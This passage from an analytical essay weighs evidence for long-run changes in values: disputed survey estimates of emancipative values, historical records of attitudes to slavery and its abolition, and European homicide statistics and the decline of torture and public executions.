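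Foa and co-authors slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that any data would show a rising trend after this treatment. A country whose old people scored well above its young people would still show a fall. But their charts do show the problem in several large developing countries, including Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkey, where the surveys show declines and the estimates show rises.

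The subtraction is supposed to capture change within cohorts, but Welzel took the figure of 0.002 from the average yearly rise in countries with repeated surveys. That appears to be the rise in whole populations. If so, it already includes the effect of cohort replacement, and his method counts that effect twice. The subtraction is also too large for the countries in dispute. At a score of 0.35, the method subtracts about 0.0012 a year, while the 29 countries gained roughly 0.0005 a year from all causes.

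Welzel defends the method mainly by showing that his estimates correlated at 0.95 with real survey results in the 446 cases where he had a survey for the same country and year. But this correlation mostly reflects differences between countries. Sweden scores high and Pakistan low in both the surveys and the estimates, which would produce a strong correlation even if the estimated trend within each country went in the wrong direction. A better test would compare the change between two surveys of a country with the change between the estimates for the same years.

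In their reply, Welzel and colleagues compare countries with at least 15 years of survey data since 1990. They find that scores rose in both autocracies and democracies, but more steeply in democracies. The two sides disagree partly because they classify countries differently. Welzel and colleagues count every country with a minimally democratic electoral system as a democracy, while Foa and co-authors count those that Freedom House rated only "partly free" as non-democracies. The two sides also average the surveys differently. They agree that scores rose more in democracies, but disagree about whether scores in the rest of the world rose slowly or hardly at all.

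The assumption that people keep their values as they age is plausible, and Inglehart's 35-year record supports it for Western Europe. But it doesn't justify the estimates for countries where the survey averages stayed flat. If young people in such a country were more emancipative for life, its average should have risen as they replaced older generations. It didn't, so either people became less emancipative as they aged or something made adults of every age less emancipative. Surveys are better evidence than these estimates wherever they exist, and in the 29 countries they show a small and uneven change. The estimated rise before 1981 may be right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the smooth curves suggest.

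### Change over time beside differences between countries and people

Is a change of 20 or 30 points in a generation a lot? It helps to compare it with the differences among people alive at the same time. Population geneticists measure how distinct two populations are with the fixation index, which is the share of all variation that lies between the populations. The rest lies between individuals within each of them. Psychologists have borrowed the index to measure cultural distance between countries, usually over many survey questions at once, and it works just as well for one country at two dates. For a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size, a simple version is

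(p1 − p2)² ÷ [4 × p × (1 − p)]

where p1 and p2 are the shares who say yes in each group and p is the average of the two. The table applies this to some WVS results.

| Comparison | Shares who say yes | Variation between the two groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homosexuality never justifiable: five Western European countries, 1981 and 2006 | 44%, 21% | 6% |
| Same question and countries, 1981: aged 65 or over and aged 18 to 24 | 75%, 34% | 17% |
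| Men have more right to scarce jobs: the same five countries, 1990 and 2006 | 34%, 20% | 2% |
| Obedience important in children: Australia, first and latest surveys | 39%, 18% | 5% |
| Same question, latest surveys: Australia and Pakistan | 18%, 49% | 11% |
| Responsibility important in children: Hong Kong, 2000 and 2021 | 19%, 52% | 12% |

Western Europe's views on homosexuality changed over 25 years by much less than the difference between its oldest and youngest adults in 1981. Australia's views on obedience changed by about half the current difference between Australia and Pakistan. The growing emphasis on responsibility in Hong Kong is an exception. In 2000, 53% of Canadians named responsibility as an important quality in children, compared with 19% of people in Hong Kong. By the latest surveys, Canada was at 47% and Hong Kong at 52%, so the 34-point gap had closed and slightly reversed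 within about twenty years.

Broader measures suggest that countries usually differ from each other more than one country changes in a few decades. The emancipative values index averages 0.60 in the West and 0.36 in Foa and co-authors' 29 countries. Closing that gap would take 120 years at the yearly rise of 0.002 that Welzel found in countries with repeated surveys. In Western Europe, the ratio of materialists to post-materialists halved twice in 35 years, from four to one to about one to one. Inglehart reports 55 materialists for every post-materialist in Pakistan and five post-materialists for every materialist in Sweden, a difference of about eight halvings.

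Both kinds of difference look small compared with the differences between individuals. In every row of the table, at least 83% of the variation is between people in the same group. For answers on a scale, the share of variation between two dates is the square of the shift in SDs, divided by four. A shift of 0.8 SD, which few of the 56 questions exceeded in any of the eight countries, therefore leaves 84% of the variation between people interviewed at the same date. If the answers follow a bell curve and the shift was towards approval, a random person from the later date will be more approving than a random person from the earlier one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. With a shift of 0.3 SD, the figure is 58%.

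## What do documents show about attitudes to slavery before and after abolition?

Attitudes to slavery have changed much more than the values tracked by the World Values Survey. For most of recorded history, nearly everyone who wrote about slavery treated it as an ordinary part of life. Today no country's law lets one person own another. Historians infer the change in attitudes from books, sermons, petitions, votes and laws, and from what enslaved people said and did.

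### Early objections

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. In his view, someone who can plan should rule someone who can only carry out plans with his body, and this benefits both. He also reports that others argued that slavery was unjust because only convention makes one man a slave and another free. Almost nothing by those critics survives, so someone relying only on the surviving texts would conclude that hardly any Greeks objected, even though Aristotle thought the objection worth answering.

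About seven centuries later Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, preached on a verse of Ecclesiastes in which the speaker boasts of buying slaves. One of his arguments was that nobody can own an equal, a member of the same species (summarised in Bergadá, *Slavery criticism in the 'Homily IV on the Ecclesiastes'*, 1990). Hart, in *The 'Whole Humanity'* (2009), says that no other surviving ancient text condemns slavery so fiercely. Huffmaster (2019) reads the sermon as theology rather than a call for abolition, with slavery as a foil for God's authority, and notes that most people of the time accepted slavery, inside the church and outside it. Even on that reading, the moral argument existed some 1,400 years before a mass movement took it up, so the change in the eighteenth century wasn't caused by someone thinking of it for the first time.

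Quaker records show how slowly arguments against slavery could work, even in a small religious community. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest to their fellow Quakers. They appealed to the rule of treating others as you would wish to be treated, and recalled how people crossing the sea feared that Turkish ships would capture and enslave them. They also asked whether the enslaved had as much right to fight for their freedom as the owners had to keep them. The local meeting found this too weighty to decide and passed it upwards, and the yearly meeting declined to rule on it. Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776, 88 years later, when practically every adult of 1688 was dead. They then expelled members who refused to free their slaves, which accounts for some of the later unanimity.

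### The British petitions

Quakers were also prominent in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, which began in earnest in 1787. *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998) found that about a third of those who wrote to the London committee with petitions in 1792 were Quakers, and that in England the share was closer to half.

Parliament received about 100 petitions against the slave trade in 1788, a third of them from town corporations or local officials. In 1792 it received 519, more than 80% of which were open to a town's inhabitants in general. The historian Seymour Drescher estimated that 390,000 people signed the 1792 petitions, extrapolating from the 44 with known totals. The publisher of *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery* (Oldfield, 1998) gives 400,000. Drescher's estimate implies an average of about 750 names per petition,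 which Jones thinks is slightly high because many of the new petitions came from places little more than villages. Glasgow raised over 13,000 names, but the whole county of Shropshire raised only 464. An average of 500 names would reduce the total to about 260,000.

The table compares the signatures with the adult population, on the assumption that half the population was aged 20 or over and half of those adults were men. Britain had roughly 10 million people in 1792, 12.7 million in 1814 and 16.7 million in 1833. The table's lower figure for 1833 includes Ireland.

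| Year | What the petitioners wanted | Signatures | Rough share of adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1792 | An end to the British slave trade | 390,000 | 16% of men |
| 1814 | No revival of the French slave trade | 750,000 | 24% of men |
| 1833 | Freedom for slaves in British colonies | over 1.3 million | 11% to 16% of men and women |

The figures for 1814 come from Jones, and those for 1833 from Huzzey and Miller (2020), in *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*. These are large numbers for a country where most people could not vote. But the petitioners were asking for different things, so the figures don't show opposition to slavery rising and falling. In 1788 the London committee advertised that ending slavery itself had never been part of its plan, and it had to repeat the point in 1792. Someone could sign against shipping more Africans across the Atlantic and still accept the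 enslavement of those already there. The 1814 petitions drew the highest share of men, and their demand was the safest, because Britain had already left the trade and even Caribbean slave-owners could support stopping the French, as Huzzey points out in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*.

The number of petitions also depended on organisers. In 1788, when the London committee had almost ignored Scotland, the country sent only a few, mostly through its presbyteries. In 1792, after the committee had sent William Dickson on a tour of the country, Scotland sent 185, according to the National Library of Scotland. Scottish opinion of the slave trade probably didn't change that much in four years. More likely, many Scots already disliked the trade, or came to dislike it once they heard about it, and Dickson's tour gave them a chance to sign a petition.

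Not everyone who signed a petition did so from conviction. Huzzey and Miller note that people might sign nineteenth-century petitions out of obligation to others, and that paid canvassers sometimes forged names. *The Signatures of Social Structure* (2019) found that the places where people gathered in Manchester affected who signed against the slave trade, beyond the effects of family ties, congregations and occupations. Historians can seldom check the names, because almost all the original petitions to the Commons were either routinely cleared out or lost in the fire that burned down Parliament in 1834. A missing name is even weaker evidence of what a person believed. Women did not sign in 1792, so the petitions don't show how many women agreed with them. In 1833, 187,157 women signed a single petition in ten days.

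Giving up sugar took more commitment than signing a petition. Thomas Clarkson, who campaigned against the slave trade, guessed that up to 300,000 people stopped buying slave-grown sugar in 1791–92. He was judging support for his own cause, and some people abstained as a political tactic. Many members of the London abolition committee went back to eating sugar after the Commons voted for the slave trade to end in 1796, though it continued until 1807. But the boycott reached people whom petitions left out, including women and children.

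### Did values change, or did interests?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that British slavery grew and then ended because of economic interests. In his account, profits from slavery helped finance British industry, but once the West Indian plantations declined, manufacturers had more to gain from free trade than from protecting the planters' sugar. Drescher replied that the slave colonies were still valuable when Parliament ended the slave trade, so abolition went against Britain's economic interest. He also pointed to the abolition petitions, which drew support from every class.

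Economic interests clearly mattered to opponents of abolition. Drescher's *The Breakthrough 1787–92* reports that in 1792 carpenters in Liverpool, the main slaving port, discussed pulling down abolitionists' houses if the trade ended. Manchester fits Williams's account less well. Its manufacturers sold cloth to the slave traders, yet one petition from the town against the trade had 10,639 signatures, over a fifth of the population, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*.

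The petitions mixed moral and practical reasons. After the enslaved people of the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791, organisers urged supporters to argue that ending the slave trade would make British colonies safer. Sheffield's petition made this argument. York's corporation sent its petition to its MPs with a request to look into the high price of sugar.

Votes in Parliament are also hard to interpret as evidence of attitudes. The Commons rejected abolition of the trade by 163 votes to 88 in 1791 and approved it by 283 to 16 in 1807. In 1807 the government backed the measure, and many MPs stayed away. The electorate then changed before the 1833 vote to free the slaves. The Reform Act of 1832 took seats from small boroughs and gave them to growing towns, and abolitionists asked candidates to pledge support for immediate emancipation. Jones reports that about 200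 MPs who favoured immediate emancipation won seats in the first election under the new rules, while the number who supported the West Indian planters halved to about 20. Some of the change in Parliament's vote therefore came from a change in who elected its members.

Drescher is more convincing on why so many people signed, since Glasgow weavers and Shropshire clergymen shared no economic interest that would explain it. But most signatories had little to lose, so the petitions are good evidence that hundreds of thousands of people thought the trade wrong, and weaker evidence that they would have given up much to end it. The closest the public came to paying for abolition was the £20 million in compensation that Parliament granted to slave-owners in 1833. Many provincial abolitionists objected because they thought it wrong to pay people for giving up what they had no right to own. The freed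 people received nothing, and the law required most of them to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices". The apprenticeships ended in 1838, after further petitions that gathered over 1.1 million signatures that year.

### From "necessary evil" to "positive good"

In the American South, where much of the white population's wealth depended on slavery, published defences of it grew stronger over the same decades. Thomas Jefferson, a Virginian planter and later president, wrote in the 1780s that slavery corrupted the masters and that he trembled at the thought of God's justice. He owned more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed very few. Many educated Southerners of his generation called slavery an inherited evil that they could not safely end.

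As late as 1832, after the revolt led by the enslaved preacher Nat Turner, Virginia's lower house openly debated whether to abolish slavery gradually, and voted 73 to 58 against acting. Five years later, Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the US Senate that slavery was "a positive good" for both races. In the 1850s George Fitzhugh, a Virginian lawyer, argued that factory owners used up free workers and abandoned them in sickness and old age, while masters supported their slaves for life. He concluded that slavery was right in principle whatever the worker's colour, a view few other defenders of slavery shared. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the new Confederacy, said that Jefferson and most leading men of his time had thought slavery wrong in principle, and that the Confederacy rested on the opposite idea.

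Slaveholders' interests explain the timing fairly well. Cotton made slavery far more profitable, and the enslaved population of the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Abolitionists in Britain and the North were attacking slaveholders as sinners, and calling slavery a "necessary evil" was a weak defence against that charge. Slaveholders who were unwilling to give up slavery stopped condemning it instead, which brought their stated values closer to their conduct.

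Published writing probably exaggerates how much private opinion in the South changed. Southern states made it a crime to circulate anti-slavery writing, and some opponents left, including Sarah and Angelina Grimké, the daughters of a South Carolina slaveholder. By 1850, a Southerner who shared Jefferson's doubts had good reason to keep quiet. Still, educated Southerners did grow more committed to slavery over two or three generations, while educated people elsewhere were turning against it.

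Attitudes formed around slavery may also have outlived it. In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (2016), Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen matched surveys of more than 40,000 white Southerners with the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. White people in counties where that share had been high were more likely to be Republicans, to oppose affirmative action and to express resentment towards Black people. The current size of a county's Black population did not explain the pattern.

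The researchers argue that after emancipation, white landowners in those counties still depended on cheap Black labour and had the most reason to enforce racial subordination, and that families and local institutions then passed the attitudes on. The link was weaker where tractors had replaced farm workers early, which supports this explanation. But the study compares places, so some unmeasured difference between counties could be responsible, and none of the survey questions were about slavery itself. If the explanation is right, it makes interests and values harder to separate, because an economic interest in one century led to attitudes that people in another hold without sharing that interest.

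### Whose opinion changed?

Most of the documents so far record what free people thought, and usually free men. This omission matters more where more people were enslaved. In South Carolina, about 57% of people were enslaved, according to the 1860 census. Suppose that every free person there approved of slavery and every enslaved person opposed it. A pollster who counted only free people before emancipation and everyone afterwards would report a fall in approval from 100% to 43%, even if nobody had changed their mind.

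Adding enslaved people to the count makes little difference for Britain. Its colonies held about 800,000 enslaved people in 1833, compared with some 24 million people in the United Kingdom, so the total would move by only about three points. British opinion did change, or at least went from indifferent to active. In South Carolina and Jamaica, where most people were enslaved, a majority probably opposed slavery long before abolition.

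That conclusion holds only if people who resisted their own enslavement also thought slavery wrong in general, and some did not. The Maroons of Jamaica, communities descended largely from people who had escaped slavery, agreed in their 1739 treaties with the British to return later runaways. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, helped choose slaves for a plantation in Central America in 1776. By 1789, when he published his autobiography, he was one of the best-known campaigners against the slave trade. The Haitian revolution began as a revolt, but in about a decade its leaders came to reject slavery on principle, and they wrote a permanent ban on it into their constitution of 1801. So values also changed among people who had been enslaved, though from a different starting point.

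Enslaved people's testimony usually reached the public through intermediaries. In 1837 the Quaker campaigner Joseph Sturge brought James Williams, an apprentice on a Jamaican estate, to England, and abolitionists published his account of the abuse he had suffered. Jones reports that six Christian ministers signed a statement vouching for his character. The published account is therefore evidence of what happened to Williams and of the assurances British readers needed before they would believe him. The many enslaved people who never met a sponsor like Sturge left fewer words, but their escapes, revolts and lawsuits are also evidence.

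Enslaved people also changed the opinions of others. When tens of thousands of them rebelled in Jamaica in December 1831, 14 white people and 540 enslaved people died. White colonists then destroyed the chapels of missionaries whom they blamed for the revolt. Jones describes how this brought the Baptist and Methodist missionary societies into the campaign, and their congregations supplied many of the petitions of 1833. Some signers may have been angrier about the persecution of fellow Christians than about slavery itself. The petitions don't distinguish between the two motives, and for many Baptists they were probably the same.

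### After legal abolition

Legal abolition took nearly two centuries to spread around the world. France ended slavery in its colonies for good in 1848, the United States in 1865, Brazil in 1888 and Saudi Arabia in 1962. Mauritania was the last country to abolish it, in 1981, but did not make slaveholding a crime until 2007. Some of these laws came from a war or foreign pressure, so their dates don't reliably show when most people in each country turned against slavery.

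The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, or about 3.5 in every 1,000 people. States were forcing 3.9 million of them to work. The agency counts work that people do involuntarily and under threat of a penalty. This definition is broader than legal ownership, so the figure cannot be compared directly with the number of people enslaved in the nineteenth century. It does show that a public norm against forced labour can be nearly universal and still be broken often.

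Polls that come close to asking whether slavery is wrong can mislead. In 2016 YouGov asked Americans whether they approved of the executive order that freed slaves in the rebel states, and nearly a fifth of Donald Trump's supporters disapproved. But executive orders were in dispute at the time, and the poll also asked about other presidents' orders, so some people may have been objecting to that use of presidential power rather than to freeing the slaves.

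Recent referendums show more clearly the limits of the norm against slavery. The US constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In November 2024, California voters rejected a measure to ban involuntary servitude in the state's prisons, by about 53% to 47%. Nevada voters approved a similar measure the same month, but their ballot used the word "slavery", which California's did not. Many people who would condemn anything called slavery apparently accept compulsory work for prisoners.

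The size of the whole change can only be estimated roughly. If 5% of free adults in Britain thought slavery wrong in 1750 and 95% did in 1900, the latent-scale shift would be 3.3 SD over six generations of 25 years, or 0.55 SD per generation. With 1% and 99%, it would be 4.7 SD, or nearly 0.8 SD per generation. Both pairs of percentages are guesses, and the measure is least reliable near 0% and 100%. Still, the pace is roughly in line with the fastest changes in the World Values Survey, a few of which exceeded 0.8 SD within four decades. On these assumptions, opinion on slavery moved so far mainly because it kept moving in the same direction for so long.

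## Did violence and cruelty decline, and does the decline show a change in values?

The evidence for past opinion about slavery is mainly what people wrote, signed and voted for. For violence, there are also records of killings, which coroners and courts kept for centuries before opinion polls existed. These records suggest that western Europeans killed one another far less often in 1900 than in 1600. Over roughly the same period, governments gave up judicial torture and began to move executions out of public view. But a fall in violence is a change in behaviour, which may not reflect a change in values. People may hurt each other less because they have come to think it wrong, or because they can now take their quarrels to court, fear the police more, or no longer carry knives.

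### Estimating a medieval homicide rate

The University of Cambridge's *Medieval Murder Maps* describes how suspicious deaths were investigated in fourteenth-century England. The coroner came, and the bailiff assembled a jury of local men. The jurors heard witnesses and named a suspect, and a scribe summarised their findings on a roll. Juries sometimes guessed at the killer, but there was usually less doubt that someone had been killed. Historians calculate the yearly homicide rate per 100,000 people by dividing the number of killings on the surviving rolls by the number of years covered and by the population, then multiplying by 100,000.

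London's rolls contain 142 killings, about 16 a year, according to the Violence Research Centre's *The historical background*. If the city had 80,000 people, its rate was 20 killings per 100,000 people a year. But population estimates run from 40,000 to 100,000, so the rate could be from 16 to 40. London's rate in 2023 was about 1.2, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Medieval England’s murder hot spots revealed in new ‘killer map’* (2025).

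In a small town, small errors matter much more. Oxford had about 7,000 people. Suppose that its rolls show five killings a year, but that one death a year may be misclassified or missing and that the population may be wrong by 1,500. The possible rates per 100,000 are:

| Killings a year | Population 5,500 | Population 7,000 | Population 8,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 73 | 57 | 47 |
| 5 | 91 | 71 | 59 |
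| 6 | 109 | 86 | 71 |

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, and published estimates for Oxford cover a similar range. The historian Carl Hammer put the rate at 110 killings per 100,000 people a year. He had rolls for six years but left out the first and last because he thought their low counts meant records were missing. The criminologist Manuel Eisner and the historian Stephanie Brown later estimated 60 to 75. The Swedish town of Vadstena had only about 400 residents for part of the seventeenth century, so one killing every two years would produce a rate of 125.

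Where no coroners' rolls survive, historians often have to use court records, which leave out the many killers who never stood trial. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) cites a comparison of Amsterdam's court records with its records of body inspections, which found that perhaps as few as one killing in ten brought a suspect to court. Later, a larger share of killers stood trial, so this particular error makes the decline in killings look smaller than it was.

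### The European series

Eisner collected about 390 homicide rate estimates from more than ninety publications, covering the period before national statistics began, and combined them with later national figures. The table gives his averages per 100,000 people for selected periods. Brackets mark averages based on fewer than five estimates.

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
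| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | (56) |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | (73) |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | (6) | 24 | 11 | (32) |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | (7) | (12) |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The decline in violence seems to have begun in England and the Low Countries. Sweden followed from about 1620 and caught up quickly, while much of Italy stayed violent until the nineteenth century. Some of the measured change comes from differences in the records. For example, the apparent halving in Germany and Switzerland around 1400 probably reflects a switch from lists of banished suspects, many of whom had fled, to trial records.

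Kent has the best continuous series of homicide rates. The historian J. S. Cockburn found that the county's rate fell from between 3 and 6 per 100,000 people to between 0.3 and 0.7 from 1560 to 1985. For the years up to 1800, he used papers from the King's Bench, a royal court, as well as the county assizes. Roth (2001) points out that a count of assize indictments alone misses killings for which those courts indicted nobody.

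### How much of the decline survives criticism?

Critics who went back to the sources behind Eisner's database argue that its errors don't cancel out. Historians expect the Middle Ages to have been violent, so they tend to treat high counts as accurate and low ones as incomplete. For Nuremberg, Martin Schüßler calculated homicide rates of 20 or more by leaving out years with no recorded killings, even though the register listed other crimes in many of them. With those years included, the average is about 7.5.

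Homicide rates also depend on uncertain population figures. An older estimate gave the county of Sussex about 28,000 people in the late sixteenth century, while newer work suggests 103,000, which cuts its homicide rate from 10.1 to 3.0. Cities also drew carters, soldiers and traders who could kill or die there without being counted as residents. The critics conclude that nobody has yet proved a decline since the Middle Ages, but they accept that violence seems to have fallen in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in several of the better-documented places, including Stockholm, Amsterdam and Frankfurt.

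The *AHSV Civilization Thesis*, a supplement to Randolph Roth's book *American Homicide*, reaches a similar view from Eisner's own data. It argues that western European homicide rates rose and fell between the thirteenth and early seventeenth centuries but did not decline overall, and that they peaked during the plague, famine and war in the decades around 1400.

Pieter Spierenburg, who produced the Amsterdam estimates, had answered an earlier critique by the historian Gerd Schwerhoff in *Theorizing in Jurassic Park*. He pointed out that Schwerhoff's own figures had led Schwerhoff to conclude that violence was relatively high in the late Middle Ages and decreased from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century. Eisner's defence is that errors of about 50% matter little beside a tenfold to fiftyfold fall. That works for the overall direction, but it is less convincing for the medieval starting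 point, where the choice of which years to count can more than halve a rate. The fall after about 1600 is well supported, at least in north-western Europe. It is not known whether people in 1350 were three times or ten times as likely to kill as people in 1600.

Better medical care explains part of the difference between medieval and modern rates. Of the 142 victims in London's rolls, 55 died within two hours, and even a modern hospital probably couldn't have saved most of them. Another 54 survived for more than a day, and modern treatment would probably have saved most of these. If modern medicine had saved everyone who survived the first day, London's medieval rate would drop from 20 to about 12. If it had saved everyone who survived the first two hours, the rate would be about 8, still more than six times that of 2023. Medicine can't explain the fall between 1600 and 1850, since most historians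 think doctors did little to help the wounded survive before the late nineteenth century.

### Who stopped killing whom

The age and sex of people who commit serious violence have hardly changed. Women have typically made up between 5% and 12% of those accused of homicide, assault or robbery in European records since the thirteenth century. The average violent offender in the French town of Douai in the early sixteenth century was 26.6 years old, and the average American homicide offender in 1999 was 28.6. If homicide fell at least tenfold while young men still committed most of it, new ideas about youth or women's place in society probably didn't cause the decline.

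Eisner found an exception in early eighteenth-century Stockholm, where women made up over 40% of people charged with murder or manslaughter. Many were suicidal and believed that suicide led to hell, so they killed someone else, usually their own child, expecting to repent, be executed and go to heaven. This belief about the afterlife raised the homicide rate among people who presumably did not think killing was acceptable.

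The kind of killing did change. In thirteenth-century England, the homicide rate was about 22 per 100,000, and about 5% of homicides were within the family. By the 1850s and 1860s, the rate was about 1 and the family share was 55%. These figures imply that killings within the family roughly halved, from 1.1 to 0.55 per 100,000, while all other killings fell more than 45-fold, from about 21 to 0.45. Medieval juries may have missed some deaths at home, which would make the decline in family killings larger. Even so, most of the overall fall came from men no longer killing other men in taverns, streets and fields. A general revulsion against violence ought to have reduced killings of wives and children nearly as much.

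The rich also withdrew from violence. Nobles made up about 4% of the population of fourteenth-century Venice but 18% of its recorded violent offenders. On Sardinia in the late eighteenth century, nobles killed at about the same rate as everyone else, roughly 37 per 100,000. In Amsterdam, wealthy churchgoers seem to have stopped fighting after about 1620, while poorer men kept settling quarrels with knives for several more decades.

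### Torture, executions and blood sports

In January 1757 Robert-François Damiens stabbed Louis XV of France with a penknife and wounded him slightly. That March, in a packed square in Paris, executioners tore Damiens's flesh with hot pincers, poured molten lead and boiling oil into the wounds, and had horses pull him apart. People rented windows for the view. Giacomo Casanova, who was at one, wrote that he had to look away and cover his ears while others kept watching. The judges had copied the punishment from the 1610 sentence of Henry IV's murderer. It was unusual even in 1757, so it is poor evidence of how France normally punished people at the time.

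Courts routinely used torture to extract confessions, but the practice ended quickly. Prussia restricted it in 1740 and abolished it in 1754, Austria abolished it in 1776, and France did so in two steps, in 1780 and 1788. Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) had argued that torture acquits strong criminals and condemns weak innocents. But the legal historian John Langbein, in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), traced its decline to an earlier change in the rules of evidence. Continental judges had needed either two eyewitnesses or a confession to sentence anyone to death. During the seventeenth century they gained the power to send people to the galleys or the workhouse on weaker evidence, so they no longer depended on confessions, and rulers gave up little when they later abolished torture.

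Parliament raised the number of capital offences in English law from about 50 in 1688 to more than 200 by the early nineteenth century, then cut it to a handful by 1861. Practice was milder than the law. Courts in England and Wales sentenced about 35,000 people to death between 1770 and 1830, but only about 7,000 were hanged. Jurors often valued stolen goods just below the amount that made the theft a capital offence. In 1830, bankers petitioned Parliament to stop hanging forgers, because juries were reluctant to convict and forgers were going free. The bankers wanted to protect their money, but they had to seek a milder penalty to do it because many jurors already thought hanging forgers was wrong.

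Executions also moved out of sight. The last public ones were in England in 1868, the United States in 1936 and France in 1939. The American and French ones still drew large crowds. About 20,000 people came to watch the hanging of Rainey Bethea in Owensboro, Kentucky, and newspaper reports of the scene embarrassed the state into ending the practice. The French government banned public executions within days of the guillotining of Eugen Weidmann at Versailles, where the crowd had been unruly. Officials were ashamed of the spectators, which suggests that officials and spectators had different standards.

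Britain stopped executing murderers in 1965, when most of the public still favoured it. In the British Social Attitudes survey, support for the death penalty fell from about three-quarters in 1986 to 48% in 2014. This was a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations on a latent scale in roughly one generation, and nearly all of it came after the law changed. Rejection of torture isn't universal either. When the International Committee of the Red Cross surveyed 16 countries in 2016, 36% of people said a captured enemy fighter could be tortured to obtain important military information, and 48% said no.

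The motive behind a ban on blood sports is often unclear. Parliament outlawed bear-baiting and cockfighting in 1835, but it left fox-hunting with hounds, a sport of landowners, legal in England and Wales until 2005. Some supporters of the 1835 law cared about animals, while others wanted sober workers and quiet streets. The historian Thomas Macaulay said the Puritans hated bear-baiting because it gave pleasure to the spectators, not because it gave pain to the bear. Bans also spread slowly, and Louisiana became the last American state to outlaw cockfighting only in 2008.

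### Changed values or changed incentives?

Most historians of crime who explain the fall in homicide start from the German sociologist Norbert Elias. In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), Elias argued that kings gradually took control of armed force, and that nobles who had relied on violence had to seek favour at court, where composure helped them more than rage. In his account, trade had a similar effect because it made people depend on strangers. People first restrained themselves out of prudence, but over generations restraint became a habit, and manners spread from the court to other classes.

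On this account, values changed in response to incentives. Self-control is strictly a capacity, and someone with plenty of it can still admire revenge. But Elias's theory also implies that people came to judge one another by their self-control, and there is some evidence of that. In the Auvergne, a poor mountain region of France, nobles withdrew from violence during the eighteenth century, as they came to prize merit and competence above honour and military virtues.

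More reliable state punishment is a simpler explanation that requires no change in values, but it is incomplete, because violence often doesn't track the strength of policing. Where courts are weak, a man who lets an insult or a theft pass invites the next one, so a reputation for violence protects him. Once the state punishes offenders reliably, he can safely walk away. But *Modernity Strikes Back?* (Eisner, 2008) reports that average homicide rates in nine European countries fell from about 2.4 per 100,000 in the 1880s to 0.8 in the 1950s. Police forces grew in that period but stayed small by later standards, and punishment generally became milder. Killings did soar in occupied countries at the end of the Second World War. Much of the increase was probably partisan fighting, but some of it may have come from the breakdown of ordinary policing.

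Eisner credits the fall after 1850 to an ideal of conduct taught by schools, churches, trade unions and advice books. A respectable man controlled himself, drank little and found his happiness at home. This would be a real change in values, and it fits with the decline being steepest among young men in public places. But Eisner reaches this explanation largely by ruling out others, and advice books are better evidence of what people were told than of what they believed. Swedes also halved their alcohol consumption between the 1860s and the 1930s, which would have prevented many fights even among men whose views on fighting had not changed.

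The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the strongest case for changed values in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He describes a "humanitarian revolution" in the eighteenth century, when cheap books and novels led readers to imagine the suffering of people unlike themselves, and writers such as Beccaria gave them arguments against cruelty. The timing fits the end of judicial torture and the campaigns against the slave trade, but it fits the fall in homicide poorly. England's average homicide rate had already dropped from 7 per 100,000 people a year in the sixteenth century to 2 in the first half of the eighteenth, before most of the novels and before Beccaria.

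The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that rulers adopted seemingly kinder punishments without changing their aims. *Discipline and Punish* (1975) opens with Damiens's death, then gives the timetable of a Paris institution for young prisoners some eighty years later, which fixed when they rose, worked, prayed and slept. Foucault wrote that reformers wanted "not to punish less, but to punish better". In his account, a public execution was an irregular display that could turn a crowd against the king, whereas prison controlled people every hour of the day. This is a plausible explanation of many officials' motives, and of why prisons spread as the gallows declined. It does much less to explain the jurors who undervalued stolen goods, because they were making punishment less certain.

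Even if the whole fall in homicide came from a change in people, that change need not have been large. The latent-scale measure, applied to readiness to kill, assumes that only people beyond a fixed line kill in a given year. On that assumption, a fall from 20 killers per 100,000 people to 1 requires average readiness to drop by only 0.7 SD. Kent's fall from about 5 to 0.5 requires a drop of about 0.5 SD over 17 generations, or 0.03 SD per generation. The measure is unreliable at such extremes, so these figures are only illustrative, but rare behaviour can become twenty times rarer while most people change little. The same fall would occur if nobody's readiness changed but the line moved because courts became more reliable or fewer men carried knives.

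### The rise after 1960

Homicide then became more common again. Eisner compared the lowest and highest five-year averages since the war in 14 European countries. The typical low was 0.71 per 100,000, around 1960, and the typical high was 1.78, around 1992. Rates roughly quadrupled in Ireland and nearly tripled in England and Wales. Better medical care hid part of the rise in violence. Eisner cites an estimate that American homicide rates in the late 1990s would have been up to three times as high with the medicine of 1960.

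The increase looked like the earlier decline in reverse. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the risk of being killed in England and Wales rose five- to sevenfold for men aged 20 to 40, while killings within families fell slightly from about 1970. Poverty is a weak explanation, because the rise began more than a decade before the 1973 oil crisis and also occurred in Sweden, Denmark and Switzerland, where the welfare state stayed intact or grew. Eisner suggests that the old ideal of self-control and respectability had lost influence.

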